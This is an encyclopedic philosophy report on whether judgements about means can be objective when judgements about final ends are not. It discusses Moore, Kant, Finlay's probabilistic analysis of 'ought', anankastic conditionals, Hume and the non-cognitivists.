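# Whether judgements about means can be objective when judgements about final ends are not

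## Means, final ends and what it is for a judgement to be objective

People value some things as means, for what they lead to, as they value money or dental treatment. They value other things as final ends, for their own sake, as many value happiness, friendship or knowledge. According to the asymmetry thesis, judgements that something is good as a means can be objective, but judgements about final ends cannot. For example, a trial can settle whether a drug relieves headaches, but many philosophers hold that whether freedom from pain is worth wanting for its own sake has no answer apart from what people happen to feel or choose.

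The thesis belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what value judgements mean and what, if anything, could make them true. Much of its appeal is practical, because it seems to let someone who doubts that there are facts about what is ultimately worth wanting still say that bloodletting is a bad way to treat pneumonia. Whether it really does depends a good deal on what "good as a means" and "objective" mean, and both terms have several senses.

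### Valuing something for its own sake

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may want to be healthy and believe that vegetables will help, even if she dislikes eating them. An onlooker could not tell which from this choice alone. But if Alice learned of an ice cream that was just as healthy, she would switch to it if her reason was health and keep choosing vegetables if she enjoyed them more.

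In the health case, vegetables have instrumental value for Alice, which is the value of a means. In the other case, eating them has final value for her, which is the value something has as an end. One way to tell these apart is to keep asking what is good about the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and eventually the only answer left is that something "just is" good. Health can be valued as a means or as an end. Alice might want it so that she can go on working, or she might think that being healthy is itself a good way to be. Even in the second case, she could mean that health is good for the person who has it or that it is good, period. Someone can agree that a villain's health is good for the villain and still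 deny that it is a good thing.

Many writers use "intrinsic value" as another name for final value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this confuses two contrasts. One is between ends and means, and concerns whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The other is between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, and concerns whether the goodness comes from the thing itself or from another source. If she is right, a thing can have final value without having intrinsic value. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) gives mementos as an example. Suppose a woman keeps a ring because it was her grandmother's. An identical ring from a shop would not replace it, so she values this one for its relation to a person and not for its metal or shape. Yet she is not keeping it to get anything else.

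Not everyone accepts cases like this. Shelly Kagan suggested that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation has final value, or value as an end, because of what it once helped to do. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that this suggestion undermines itself. If the pen has final value, it has it because it was useful, and it was useful only because freeing slaves was good. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of something else, which final value cannot do on the accounts Kagan's side accepts. Tucker thinks that the pen has sentimental value, which people mistake for final value. This is a serious argument against the claim that the pen is good for its own sake, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that people can want such things for their own sake. The term "final end" requires only the modest claim, so the ring can be one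 of its owner's final ends even if it has no final value.

The distinction matters for objectivity because Kant and Moore, as Korsgaard reads them, disagree about what can make a thing good as an end. Immanuel Kant allowed that a thing can be good as an end because people take an interest in it, and G. E. Moore, a founder of modern metaethics, did not. If Kant was right, one can grant that something has value for its own sake and leave open whether it would have any value if nobody cared about it.

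Judgements about means raise a smaller difficulty. An anonymous commenter on Pakaluk's *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), a blog post about Korsgaard's essay, points out that she defines instrumental value by how people value a thing, and intrinsic value by the thing's own features. If people carry a charm to ward off illness, they value it as a means, so it has instrumental value on her definition. On the usage common among Moore's followers, it has none, because it does not ward off illness. The asymmetry thesis depends on the Moorean usage, because a judgement about means is not objective in the relevant sense if people can make it true by believing in the charm.

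### Moore's two questions

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) complained that moral philosophers kept confusing the question of what is good in itself with the question of what will bring the good about. He called these questions "utterly distinct" and thought that confusing them produces characteristic mistakes, such as assuming that whatever is necessary must be good in itself. Alice would make this mistake if she reasoned that because nobody stays healthy without vegetables, eating them must be worthwhile apart from any effect on her health.

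Moore thought judgements about means were hard to establish. To judge that a kind of action is good as a means, one has to know what it causes, and the same action has different effects in different circumstances. One also has to know that it will produce a better balance of good than any alternative over all its later effects, which no one can foresee. Such judgements therefore hold at best generally, for a certain period and state of society, whereas a judgement that something is good in itself, if true at all, is true everywhere. He took both kinds to be objective. He did not share the view, now held by many people, that judgements about means are more certain. Certainty is in any case separate from objectivity, since there is a fact about how many fish are in the sea even though no one knows it.

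Moore's analysis of "good as a means" makes trouble for the asymmetry thesis. For Moore, to call something good as a means is to judge both that it will have a certain effect and that the effect is good in itself. Someone who says "Vegetables are good as a means to health" then judges that vegetables produce health and that health is good. If judgements about final ends are not objective, the second of these is not objective, and it is hard to see how the whole could be. Anyone who wants to keep the thesis has to remove the goodness of health from the judgement about vegetables, with or without replacing it with something else, such as the fact that Alice wants to be healthy.

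### Three senses of "objective"

Calling a judgement objective may mean only that it can be true or false. In this sense, "Vegetables contain fibre" is objective, unlike "Eat your vegetables!"

Calling a judgement objective may mean, more demandingly, that it is true or false independently of the attitudes of whoever makes it. In this report, "objective" has this sense unless qualified. A judgement can be true or false without being objective in this sense. If Bill says "ice cream is delicious" and means that he likes ice cream, the judgement may well be true, but his liking makes it true. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, uses "subjectivism" for theories that similarly tie the goodness of ends to a psychological state such as pleasure or desire, and takes Moore's theory as the model of objectivism.

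The definition refers to the attitudes of the judge, which must be distinguished from the attitudes a judgement is about, because judgements about means often mention somebody's wants. Bill's claim that Alice wants to be healthy is about an attitude, but it is objective because its truth doesn't depend on how Bill feels about health. It isn't a judgement about a final end in the sense that matters for the thesis, since Bill is saying that Alice wants health for its own sake without judging whether health is worth wanting.

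A judgement is objective in the strongest sense if it has authority whatever one wants, meaning that it gives a person a reason to act even if doing so serves nothing she cares about. The rules of chess are objective in the ordinary sense but lack this authority. Bishops move diagonally whatever a player feels about it, but someone who has no wish to play chess can ignore the fact. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) separates semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative versions of the claim that morality is real, a division roughly parallel to the one used here. Moral judgements are the usual candidates for the strongest kind of authority, since "You ought not to torture" still seems to apply to a torturer who says that he enjoys it.

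### Two ways to doubt final ends

Non-cognitivism is the view that value judgements express attitudes, such as approval or plans, rather than beliefs about facts. The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström developed an early version in which ascriptions of value are neither true nor false. In the simplest form of the view, saying that health is good means something like "Hooray for health!". Expressing approval differs from reporting it. If Alice reports that she approves of something and Bill reports that he disapproves, both can be telling the truth, so they have not disagreed. Moore raised this objection against theories that treat value judgements as reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that, on C. L. Stevenson's emotivism, the two are expressing feelings, which can conflict. An earlier source of non-cognitivism is David Hume's claim that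 reason never moves anyone to act without a passion. Non-cognitivists still need the distinction between means and ends, because approving of vegetables for their effects differs from approving of them for their own sake.

Error theory about a class of value judgements is the view that they state beliefs, but that none of them is true because the facts they require do not exist. An atheist takes this view of claims about what God has commanded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* divides opponents of moral realism into non-cognitivists, who deny that moral claims even purport to report facts, and error theorists, who accept that they do but deny that any are true. Error theories differ in which value judgements they cover, and one limited to moral judgements might not apply to the judgement that health is worth having.

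A philosopher of either school who extends her doubts to all final ends has only the negative half of the asymmetry thesis, that judgements about final ends are not objective. To reach the positive half, that judgements about means can be objective, she must also explain why her doubts do not apply to them, and that explanation depends on their content.

### Three readings of "Alice should eat vegetables"

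Suppose Alice wants to be healthy and a friend tells her that she should eat vegetables. The friend could mean any of the following.

- *The causal reading:* eating vegetables promotes Alice's health.
- *The coherence reading:* given her aim and her beliefs about how to achieve it, Alice would be inconsistent if she did not intend to eat vegetables.
- *The unqualified reading:* Alice ought to eat vegetables, full stop.

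The causal and coherence readings lead to different conclusions when Alice has her facts wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix the tonic with petrol, which she believes is gin. Her intentions are consistent, but the drink will not be a gin and tonic. Similarly, if tonight's vegetables carry a dangerous bacterium and Alice doesn't know it, eating them will not promote her health, but it would still be inconsistent of her to leave them.

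The coherence reading is also narrower than it looks. A person who intends an end is clearly incoherent only if she fails to intend a means that she believes she must intend now to achieve that end. If Alice wants to be healthy but thinks that fruit and a daily run would do as well as the vegetables, she can refuse the vegetables without being inconsistent. Coherence can also be local, as with the encyclopedia's smoker, who wants health above all but out of habit intends to smoke and so intends to light up. These two intentions are consistent with each other but conflict with the rest of what he wants.

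Whether Alice *ought* to eat the vegetables is a further question. In the encyclopedia's example, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do so by pressing a button. Pressing it is an effective means, and he would be incoherent not to use it. On desire-based theories, what people ought to do depends on what would satisfy their strongest desires for things in themselves, so he ought to press it. On value-based theories, it depends on what is worth pursuing regardless of what anyone desires, so he presumably ought not to. Even when the end is good, the cost of a means can make it false that someone ought to take it. If someone ought to take a job in Alaska but the flight costs more than the job pays, she ought not to fly there, although flying would get her to the job.

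The asymmetry thesis is easy to accept on the causal reading. Whether vegetables promote health is a question for nutritional science, which neither non-cognitivists nor error theorists dispute. But this reading leaves out the judgement Moore included, that the effect is good in itself. Someone who cared nothing for health could accept that vegetables promote it and feel no inclination to eat them, so one may wonder whether this is a value judgement at all. If it is not, the claim that judgements about means are objective amounts to little more than the claim that judgements about causes are objective.

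The coherence reading is closer to advice, which makes it harder to defend. It is a fact about Alice's mind that her intentions and beliefs form a certain pattern, but to call the pattern a fault that she ought to correct goes beyond that fact. Philosophers largely agree that a person who intends an end but will not intend what she believes to be the necessary means violates some requirement. They disagree about whether she ought to obey that requirement, in the sense of having a reason to. If she ought to, then a defender of the thesis has to exempt at least one "ought" from doubt, and nutritional science will not establish it.

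The difficulty is clearer on the unqualified reading. A value-based theorist holds that Alice ought to eat vegetables only if health, or whatever she wants it for, is worth pursuing, so any doubt about the end is also a doubt about the means. A desire-based theorist avoids this by holding that Alice's wanting to be healthy is enough to make it true that she ought to eat vegetables. If Alice stops caring about her health, the "ought" no longer applies, much as what Kant called a hypothetical imperative binds only those who have the end in question. But the desire-based view relies on a general principle, that people ought to do what will satisfy their strongest desires. That principle is not a claim about causes, and someone who thinks that judgements about what is worth wanting merely express attitudes, or are all untrue, needs a reason to treat this principle differently.

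## Reducing "you ought to take this means" to a claim of fact

A sceptic about value would not need to exempt the desire-based principle from her doubts if she could do without it. Suppose that "Alice ought to eat vegetables", said with her health in mind, means only that eating vegetables is the most likely way for her to be healthy. The "ought" then just states a fact, so the sceptic needs no principle to connect the two. Every version of the asymmetry thesis relies on some translation of this kind for hypothetical oughts, the ones that apply to a person because of an end she has.

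### Kant on willing the means

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant found hypothetical oughts easy to explain but had difficulty with categorical oughts, which apply to people whatever their ends are. He set aside whether an optional end is good when assessing instructions for reaching it. He considered a physician's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him equal in worth to the extent that each achieves its purpose perfectly.

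Kant explained that "whoever wills the end" also wills the necessary means in his power, insofar as reason governs what he does. He called this proposition analytic, meaning that analysing its concepts is enough to show that it is true, as analysing "bachelor" shows that bachelors are unmarried. To will an end is to think of oneself as bringing it about, and so as using the means it requires.

We cannot discover the means to an end just by analysing what it is to will that end. In Kant's example, we learn from geometry that a reliable way of dividing a line into two equal parts requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. It is analytic, however, that a person who knows this and fully wills to bisect the line also wills to draw the arcs. In the later *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant assigned "technically practical" principles to theoretical philosophy, which concerns nature, and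 kept only moral principles for practical philosophy. On this view, a rule for bisecting lines is part of geometry, even though people use it to guide action.

This isn't quite the translation the sceptic wants. People often set themselves an end and then fail to take the means. If willing the means were part of willing the end, they could not fail to do so, and there would be no point in telling them what they ought to do. Korsgaard has pressed this objection, and Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, answers it by reading Kant differently. On his reading, the concept of willing an end contains "ought to will the means" rather than "wills the means". That makes sense of the text, but it leaves an "ought" inside the analysis. It also means that nobody can will an end, in Kant's strict sense, unless she ought to take the means to it. A man who sets out to be an axe murderer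 has chosen his end but has not, in that sense, willed it. Someone who doubts that there are facts about which ends are worth having can't use this notion of willing.

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends a reading that requires less of the end. In its example, a man is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that he can do so only by giving up chocolate. He faces a theoretical question about whether giving it up will work and a practical question about whether he ought to do it. He cannot consistently stay determined to lose the weight while refusing the only means. Because he still craves chocolate, he experiences this necessity as a demand, which goes away if he abandons the diet. Kong (2012), in *The normative source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, similarly argues that hypothetical imperatives are based on standards of theoretical knowledge and practical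 efficiency, not on the source of moral imperatives.

The chocolate case involves no judgement that slimness is good. But its "ought" comes from a requirement of consistency, so this is a version of the coherence reading, not the causal one. Kant offers both facts about means and an "ought", but the "ought" is not one of those facts.

### "Ought" as "most probable"

In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2009) tries to close this gap by looking at how English speakers use "ought". People say "It ought to rain tomorrow" without thinking that rain would be good or that anything has a duty to make it happen. Most philosophers treat this predictive "ought" as a different word that happens to sound the same as the normative one. Finlay thinks they are the same word and that the predictive meaning is the basic one.

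He starts with "must", which is easier. "There must be a change of government" means, roughly, that a change happens in every possible situation that fits the circumstances. "In order to earn money, you must have a job" means that you have a job in every such situation in which you earn money. This second sentence sounds like guidance, but it differs from the ordinary "must" only because "in order to earn money" narrows the range of situations.

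"Ought" is weaker than "must" and compares alternatives. On Finlay's account, "It ought to rain tomorrow" is true if rain is more likely, in the circumstances, than any relevant alternative, such as a dry day. An "ought" sentence need not be a prediction, because someone can sensibly say "It ought to have rained today, but it didn't".

The last step puts this "ought" under the phrase "in order that", as with "must". Let *C* be the circumstances, *e* the end, *p* the action and *q* any relevant alternative to it. Then "In order that *e*, it ought to be that *p*" is true if and only if, for every *q*,

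P(*p* | *C* and *e*) > P(*q* | *C* and *e*).

If we suppose that the end comes about, the action is more likely to have happened than anything the person could have done instead. Finlay's example is Max, who is running from the police. In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd if, among the possible situations in which he gets away, he is more likely to have mingled than to have slipped out of the back door or done anything else.

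This condition does not include the words "good" or "reason", or anything about what Max wants. It can be true that, in order to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd, even if he has no thought of evading arrest. A speaker who thinks that Max should give himself up can agree. Finlay makes the same point with an example like Kant's, in which one can judge, without approving of poisoning, that a murderer ought to use poison in order to escape detection. If the account is right, such judgements are objective in the ordinary sense.

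It also removes the difficulty with Moore's analysis, which included the goodness of health in the judgement about vegetables. *Confusion of Tongues*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Finlay's later book of that name, describes a parallel account of "good", on which a good thing has features that make it more likely to contribute to whatever ends are salient in the conversation. On this account, health has to be the end under discussion, but nobody has to judge that it is good.

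### A test with numbers

Finlay's truth condition is odd because it uses the probability of the action given the end. One would expect the best means to depend on the probability of the end given the action, and the two probabilities can favour different actions.

Suppose Alice has a rash and could use either of two ointments. Ointment A clears a rash 90% of the time and ointment B 50%. To clear her rash, she ought to use A. The table gives the probability that she used each ointment, given that her rash cleared, under two assumptions about how likely she was to use each one beforehand.

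| | Chance she uses it | Chance she uses it and it works | Probability she used it, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if both are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| B, if both are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A, if she tends to avoid it | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| B, if she tends to avoid A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

If Alice is as likely to use one ointment as the other, the formula correctly implies that she ought to use A. If she dislikes the smell of A and would use it only 20% of the time, she will have used B in most of the cases in which her rash clears, so the formula implies that she ought to use B. The result changes from A to B once her chance of using A falls below about 36%. But what Alice ought to use to clear a rash doesn't depend on what she is inclined to use. If it did, people could make a worse method the right one by being unwilling to use a better one.

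Finlay sees the problem and answers that "in order that" first removes from the circumstances how likely the person is to choose each action, leaving the alternatives equally likely, and then adds that the end comes about. It removes these likelihoods because speakers who give this kind of advice want to know which action would best bring about the end, and are not interested in how likely the person is to choose it. In a footnote, he suggests that this is because a person giving advice assumes the other's decision is still entirely open.

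This works arithmetically. When all the methods start out equally likely, their probabilities given success are proportional to their success rates, here 0.9 to 0.5, so the most reliable method always ranks first, however many there are. The repair also does not obviously bring back a value judgement. It would if Finlay dropped the initial likelihoods because they *ought* not to count, but he drops them because of a psychological claim about what speakers are interested in.

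Ignoring Alice's dislike of the smell leaves the likelihoods of the two ointments open, so Finlay has to set them equal. This weakens the case for a single meaning of "ought", because the predictive "ought" requires neither step. "Kitty ought to be arriving soon" may well be true because of what Kitty is likely to choose to do, and a speaker who ignored that would have little to go on. So the word keeps one meaning across the two uses only if "in order that" both adds a fact and overrides some others. That may be so, but the main evidence for it is that the formula gives wrong answers otherwise.

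A defender of the asymmetry thesis can avoid the issue. After the repair, success rates alone decide which action ranks first, so she could simply say that Alice ought to use A, in order to clear her rash, if A is more likely to clear it than anything else Alice could use. Evers (2011), in *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, summarises Finlay's view in much this way, as the claim that the action is more conducive to the salient ends than the relevant alternatives are. This version gives up the link with "It ought to rain", which matters to Finlay as a theorist of language but not to the sceptic about final ends, who only needs "ought" claims about means to state facts.

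She should also say that the action has to *bring about* the end. Otherwise, the account for "must" makes it true that in order to live to ninety, Alice must live to eighty, although turning eighty is not a means of turning ninety. Finlay thinks that such claims are odd but not false, and that listeners ordinarily assume the right kind of dependence. He adds that the analysis could include the requirement, which seems safer here. The added claim, that one thing results from another, is still not a value judgement.

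Another objection to judging means by their reliability is that the surest way for Max to evade arrest might be to shoot himself. Finlay replies that the speaker has in mind evading arrest *unharmed*, or that suicide isn't among the alternatives under discussion. Both replies give the right answer, but they rely on ends that the original sentence left out.

### "If you want to go to Harlem"

People usually talk about means with sentences like "If you want to be healthy, you ought to eat vegetables", and seldom with "in order that". It is hard to explain how such a sentence states a fact about means. Linguists call these sentences anankastic conditionals. *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (von Fintel and Iatridou 2006) credits the standard example, "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train", to Kjell Johan Sæbø.

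An ordinary "if" clause specifies which situations to consider. We assess "If it rains, the match has to stop" by considering situations in which it rains. Assessed the same way, the Harlem sentence would concern situations in which you want to go to Harlem. But in many of those you stay at home and do not take a train. The sentence seems to concern situations in which you *go* to Harlem, although the "if" clause mentions only wanting to. "Ought" raises the same difficulty as "have to".

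The grammar also doesn't show which sentences are about means. Von Fintel and Iatridou borrow two examples from the philosopher R. M. Hare. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" describes a way to get the sugar. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor" has the same form, but seeing a doctor is a way to deal with the want.

An account of "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train" has to give the goal mentioned in the sentence priority, even over goals the person cares about more. Suppose Bill would quite like to go to Harlem but wants even more to spend the evening at home. The sentence is still true of him. But staying home would best satisfy his wants overall, so an account based on all his wants makes the sentence false.

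In a 2005 manuscript, von Fintel and Iatridou posited an unspoken purpose clause, so that the sentence means something like "If you want to go to Harlem, then *to go there* you have to take the A train". Condoravdi and Lauer reject special treatment in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals* (2016) and rely instead on a new account of "want". In the sense of "want" they use, a person cannot want two things that she believes she can't have together. Phillips-Brown objects in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery* that this does not solve the problem of conflicting goals in general. The objection has some force, since people in Bill's position plainly do want both things in the everyday sense. *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) argues that the puzzle is not peculiar to these sentences and proposes a solution based on how people use language in context.

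The dispute does limited damage to the reduction. These linguists disagree about how the words combine to convey that the A train is necessary for getting to Harlem, but they all accept that the sentence conveys this. Finlay's "in order that" states the connection explicitly, and the unspoken purpose clause is close to it. The dispute does cast doubt on the idea that the person's *wanting* the end makes the "ought" true, since the want in the Harlem sentence seems to do little more than introduce the destination.

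That helps with a puzzle about inference. From "If P, then Q" and "P", one can normally conclude "Q". In *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, Silk considers someone who wants to torture innocent people as they did in medieval times. It may be true that if he wants to do that, he ought to use thumbscrews. He does want to, yet it hardly follows that he ought to torture innocent people with thumbscrews. The same can happen in harmless cases. In *Whither Anankastics?*, Dunaway and Silk observe that people can accept that if a friend wants sugar in his soup he ought to ask the waiter, and that he does want it, but still resist the unconditional claim that he ought to ask.

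Many philosophers respond by letting the "ought" govern the whole conditional. On this view, the torturer ought either to use thumbscrews or to stop wanting to torture people, and he can comply by stopping. This does not help reduce the hypothetical "ought" to a claim of fact, because it explains that "ought" by another that applies to everyone and does not translate the second into factual terms.

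Finlay's theory blocks the inference without a further "ought". His condition is that the end comes about, not that somebody wants it, so adding that the torturer wants it licenses no conclusion. A probability that holds given *e* also need not hold when *e* is dropped. If someone won a race, she probably trained hard, but it doesn't follow that she probably trained hard when we don't assume she won. Finlay (2009), in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, argues that avoiding all such problems requires indefinitely many senses of "ought", and that relativity to ends can supply them while the word keeps one meaning. Blocking the inference gives his theory an advantage over the desire-based view, on which the torturer ought to buy thumbscrews if his wants are strong enough.

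### Where the advice goes

One may still object that Finlay's translation includes the facts that good advice depends on but leaves out the advice. When the friend tells Alice that she ought to eat vegetables, he is advising her to eat them, and a table of success rates contains no advice.

Finlay agrees that his truth condition contains no recommendation, but he denies that the meaning of "ought" should contain one, because people can use a sentence to recommend something without the recommendation being part of what the sentence means. If a theatre is on fire and an usher calls out "There's an exit on the left", he is telling people to use it, but nobody concludes that "exit" or "left" expresses a recommendation. The usher only needs to say where the exit is because he knows that everyone wants to get out. Finlay thinks that instrumental oughts work in the same way. Saying which action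 is most likely to achieve an end is a way of advising that action when speaker and hearer share the end, but merely gives information when the end matters to neither of them.

The way people take back such remarks supports him. If a bystander tells Max "You ought to mingle with the crowd" and then learns that Max does not want to escape, he will probably withdraw the remark, as one would expect if its point depended on an end he took Max to have. The bystander could still answer the technical question of what Max ought to do in order to escape.

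Other uses of "ought" are harder to reduce to a claim of fact. Finlay imagines telling Grover that he ought to brush his teeth more often. On learning that Grover doesn't care about his health, the speaker doesn't withdraw the remark and may well repeat it more forcefully. According to Finlay, a speaker who leaves the end unstated talks as if everyone present shared it. When they obviously don't, the speaker is in effect demanding that they should, as when a parent announces "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" to a child who has just done so. The speaker is still stating a fact about what preserves Grover's health, but is also demanding that he care about it by leaving that end unstated.

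On this analysis, a statement about a final end conveys very little. "Grover ought to preserve his health" may mean only that in order to preserve his health he ought to preserve his health, which is trivially true. Only the demand that he do so is worth arguing about. Finlay's position is therefore very like the asymmetry thesis, with informative facts about means but demands about final ends.

Finlay acknowledges a drawback of this view. Cepheus, in the Greek myth, must choose between saving his kingdom and saving his daughter Andromeda. Suppose these are his only ends, and he asks which he ought to save. The "ought" cannot be relative to either end, since that would settle the matter trivially, and he has no third end to appeal to. Finlay concludes that there is no intelligible question about what Cepheus ought to do, and that he can only decide. Many people will find this hard to accept,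 because a father in that position would seem to be looking for an answer. Finlay also concedes that speakers do not ordinarily take their oughts to be relative to ends, so he has to say that they can be wrong about what they mean.

These problems mainly affect his account of final ends. For means, the reply about context is convincing as far as it goes, and it limits the asymmetry thesis. The judgement that vegetables are Alice's likeliest route to health is objective, but it becomes advice only when combined with an attitude to her health. Whether having the end also *requires* her to take the means is a separate question, and Finlay himself doubts that it does. Someone who thinks Alice would do better to enjoy her ice cream and take her chances can agree with everything the friend has said about vegetables and still advise her not to bother with them.

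## How non-cognitivists separate belief from attitude in a value judgement

Non-cognitivists say that an ordinary value judgement contains both a belief, which can be true or false, and an attitude, which cannot. They use this division, which goes back at least to Hume, to explain why people who agree about vegetables may still advise Alice differently. If judgements about means contained only the belief, and judgements about final ends only the attitude, the asymmetry thesis would follow.

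### Hume on unreasonable passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant cares about the arithmetic in his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. When a person does care about something, she also comes to care about whatever she believes will bring it about, and she uses reasoning to work out what will.

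Hume also held that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, cannot conflict with reason. Anger, like thirst, does not represent the world, so it cannot represent the world wrongly. He allowed people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. Someone may fear a burglar who does not exist, or she may choose means that will not achieve her end because she is wrong about causes and effects. Even then, he added, strictly speaking the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. On his view, someone who has made no false judgement is not being unreasonable, even if she would rather see the whole world destroyed than have her finger scratched.

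Hume's account looks like an early statement of the asymmetry thesis, but it covers only one way of going wrong about means, which is to act on a false belief. If Alice eats sweets for her health because she thinks sugar prevents colds, Hume can say she is mistaken. But suppose she wants to be healthy, knows that vegetables are the only way, and still doesn't eat them. She need not believe anything false, so neither of Hume's cases fits her.

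Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume would have found nothing irrational in a person who wants an end but will not adopt the means. Philosophers now use "Humean" as a name for instrumentalism, the view that working out how to satisfy one's desires is the only kind of practical reasoning. An instrumentalist would call this person irrational, because her reasoning about means should affect what she wants. Suppose a man wants a persimmon, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still feels no inclination to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, Hume doesn't think reason requires the man to feel that inclination, so the man has made no mistake. Most people would feel it, and Millgram suggests that evolution would explain why.

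Millgram rejects the reading on which Hume denied only that reason *alone* produces action, which would leave room for reasoning that starts from desires. Almost all reasoning needs premises, he argues, so needing a desire as a premise would show nothing special about practical reasoning. In his view, Hume meant that reasoning ends with a conclusion about causes, and that a passion's response to that conclusion is a further event outside the reasoning. Millgram doesn't claim that Hume's arguments should convert anyone. Hume assumes that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical, and a believer in practical reasoning will ask why it isn't a third kind.

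Jean Hampton also concluded that Hume was no instrumentalist, in the same issue of *Hume Studies* (1995). Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, describes modern "Humean" theories as descendants of Hume's views, and doubts that he had a theory of practical rationality at all. But *Hume and instrumental reason* suggests recasting his arguments on assumptions central to modern instrumentalism, and *Humean Rationality* (2025) finds normative elements in his account of practical decisions. On the point relevant here, the text seems to favour Millgram, because Hume calls something unreasonable only if it involves a false judgement. If so, Hume supports the asymmetry thesis on the causal reading, on which a judgement about means just states what causes what, but not on the coherence reading, on which Alice is at fault for wanting health and knowingly refusing the means.

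### A dispute about thrift

A. J. Ayer turned the division between belief and attitude into a theory of moral language. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that a person who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only one fact, that the other person stole the money. On his view, the word "wrongly" expresses the speaker's feeling about the theft, as a tone of horror would.

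Suppose one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice. Ayer accepted that on his theory they do not contradict each other, since neither has stated anything that could be true or false. To explain why they seem to be arguing, he claimed that people never really dispute about value, only about fact. The first man might point out that savers cope better when they fall ill. The second might reply that savers put off their pleasures until they are too old to enjoy them. Each hopes that correcting the other's view of the facts will bring him to feel the same way. Ayer thought this often works because people with the same upbringing tend to respond to the same facts in the same way. If the men agree on all the facts and still feel differently, they have no arguments left and may resort to abuse.

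It is hard to believe that people who agree on the facts have nothing left to disagree about. C. L. Stevenson kept most of Ayer's account but corrected this part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* sets out his distinction between disagreement in belief, in which two people's beliefs cannot both be true, and disagreement in attitude, in which their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. If two people want to dine together, but one wants music and the other wants quiet, they disagree in attitude though neither need be wrong about anything. A boy may agree with his mother about the dangers of football and still want to play.

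Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. When a union and a company argue over wages, they may differ about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company earns. But agreeing on these facts doesn't end the dispute if the union still favours a rise and the company still opposes it. The dispute can also end with the facts unsettled, if both sides come to favour the same wage. Similarly, two men who differ over thrift may agree on all the facts and still disagree in attitude.

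To distinguish belief from attitude, Stevenson imagined a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may believe that the move is strong, or he may know that it is weak and want to give his opponent a chance. Changing either his beliefs or how much he wants to win, while holding the other constant, could alter the move. This is a good way to separate a mistake about means from a difference in ends, but it is harder to apply when something is both a means and an end. In the chapter on intrinsic and extrinsic value in *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson allows that two people can agree in attitude towards something that one values as an end and the other only as a means. For example, both might praise thrift for years before discovering that they value it differently.

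The leading logical empiricists Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach separated belief from attitude by the form of the statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, Carnap took "Killing is evil" to mean the same as "Do not kill", and concluded that there is no moral knowledge and no moral error. Reichenbach, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics*, regarded commands and other speech acts as instruments that people build with the help of propositions but that are not themselves true or false. Both men treated statements about means as ordinary factual claims, such as the statement that thrift is good *for* providing against illness. But they thought that someone who calls thrift good with no purpose in mind issues something like a command or announces a decision.

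Non-cognitivists can safely exempt judgements about means because the exemption covers so little. "Effective" could replace "good" in "good for providing against illness" without loss of meaning, and nobody thought non-cognitivism applied to "effective".

### Calling a means rational

People also judge means as "rational" or "irrational", and Carnap's exemption does not obviously cover these judgements. Suppose again that Alice wants to be healthy, knows that only vegetables will keep her healthy, and refuses to eat them. One friend calls her irrational. Another, who shares the view that Millgram finds in Hume, sees only an unusual lack of inclination. The friends agree about vegetables and about everything going on in Alice's mind, so by Stevenson's test their remaining disagreement is one of attitude.

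According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proposed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that to call an action rational is roughly to express acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. To call it irrational is to express acceptance of a system that forbids it. The norms are rules that classify factually described actions as forbidden, permitted or required. So the friend who calls Alice irrational expresses acceptance of a rule against keeping an end while refusing the known means. In a 2003 book, Gibbard replaced acceptance of norms with a state more like intending, so that judging what Alice ought to do resembles planning what to do in her place.

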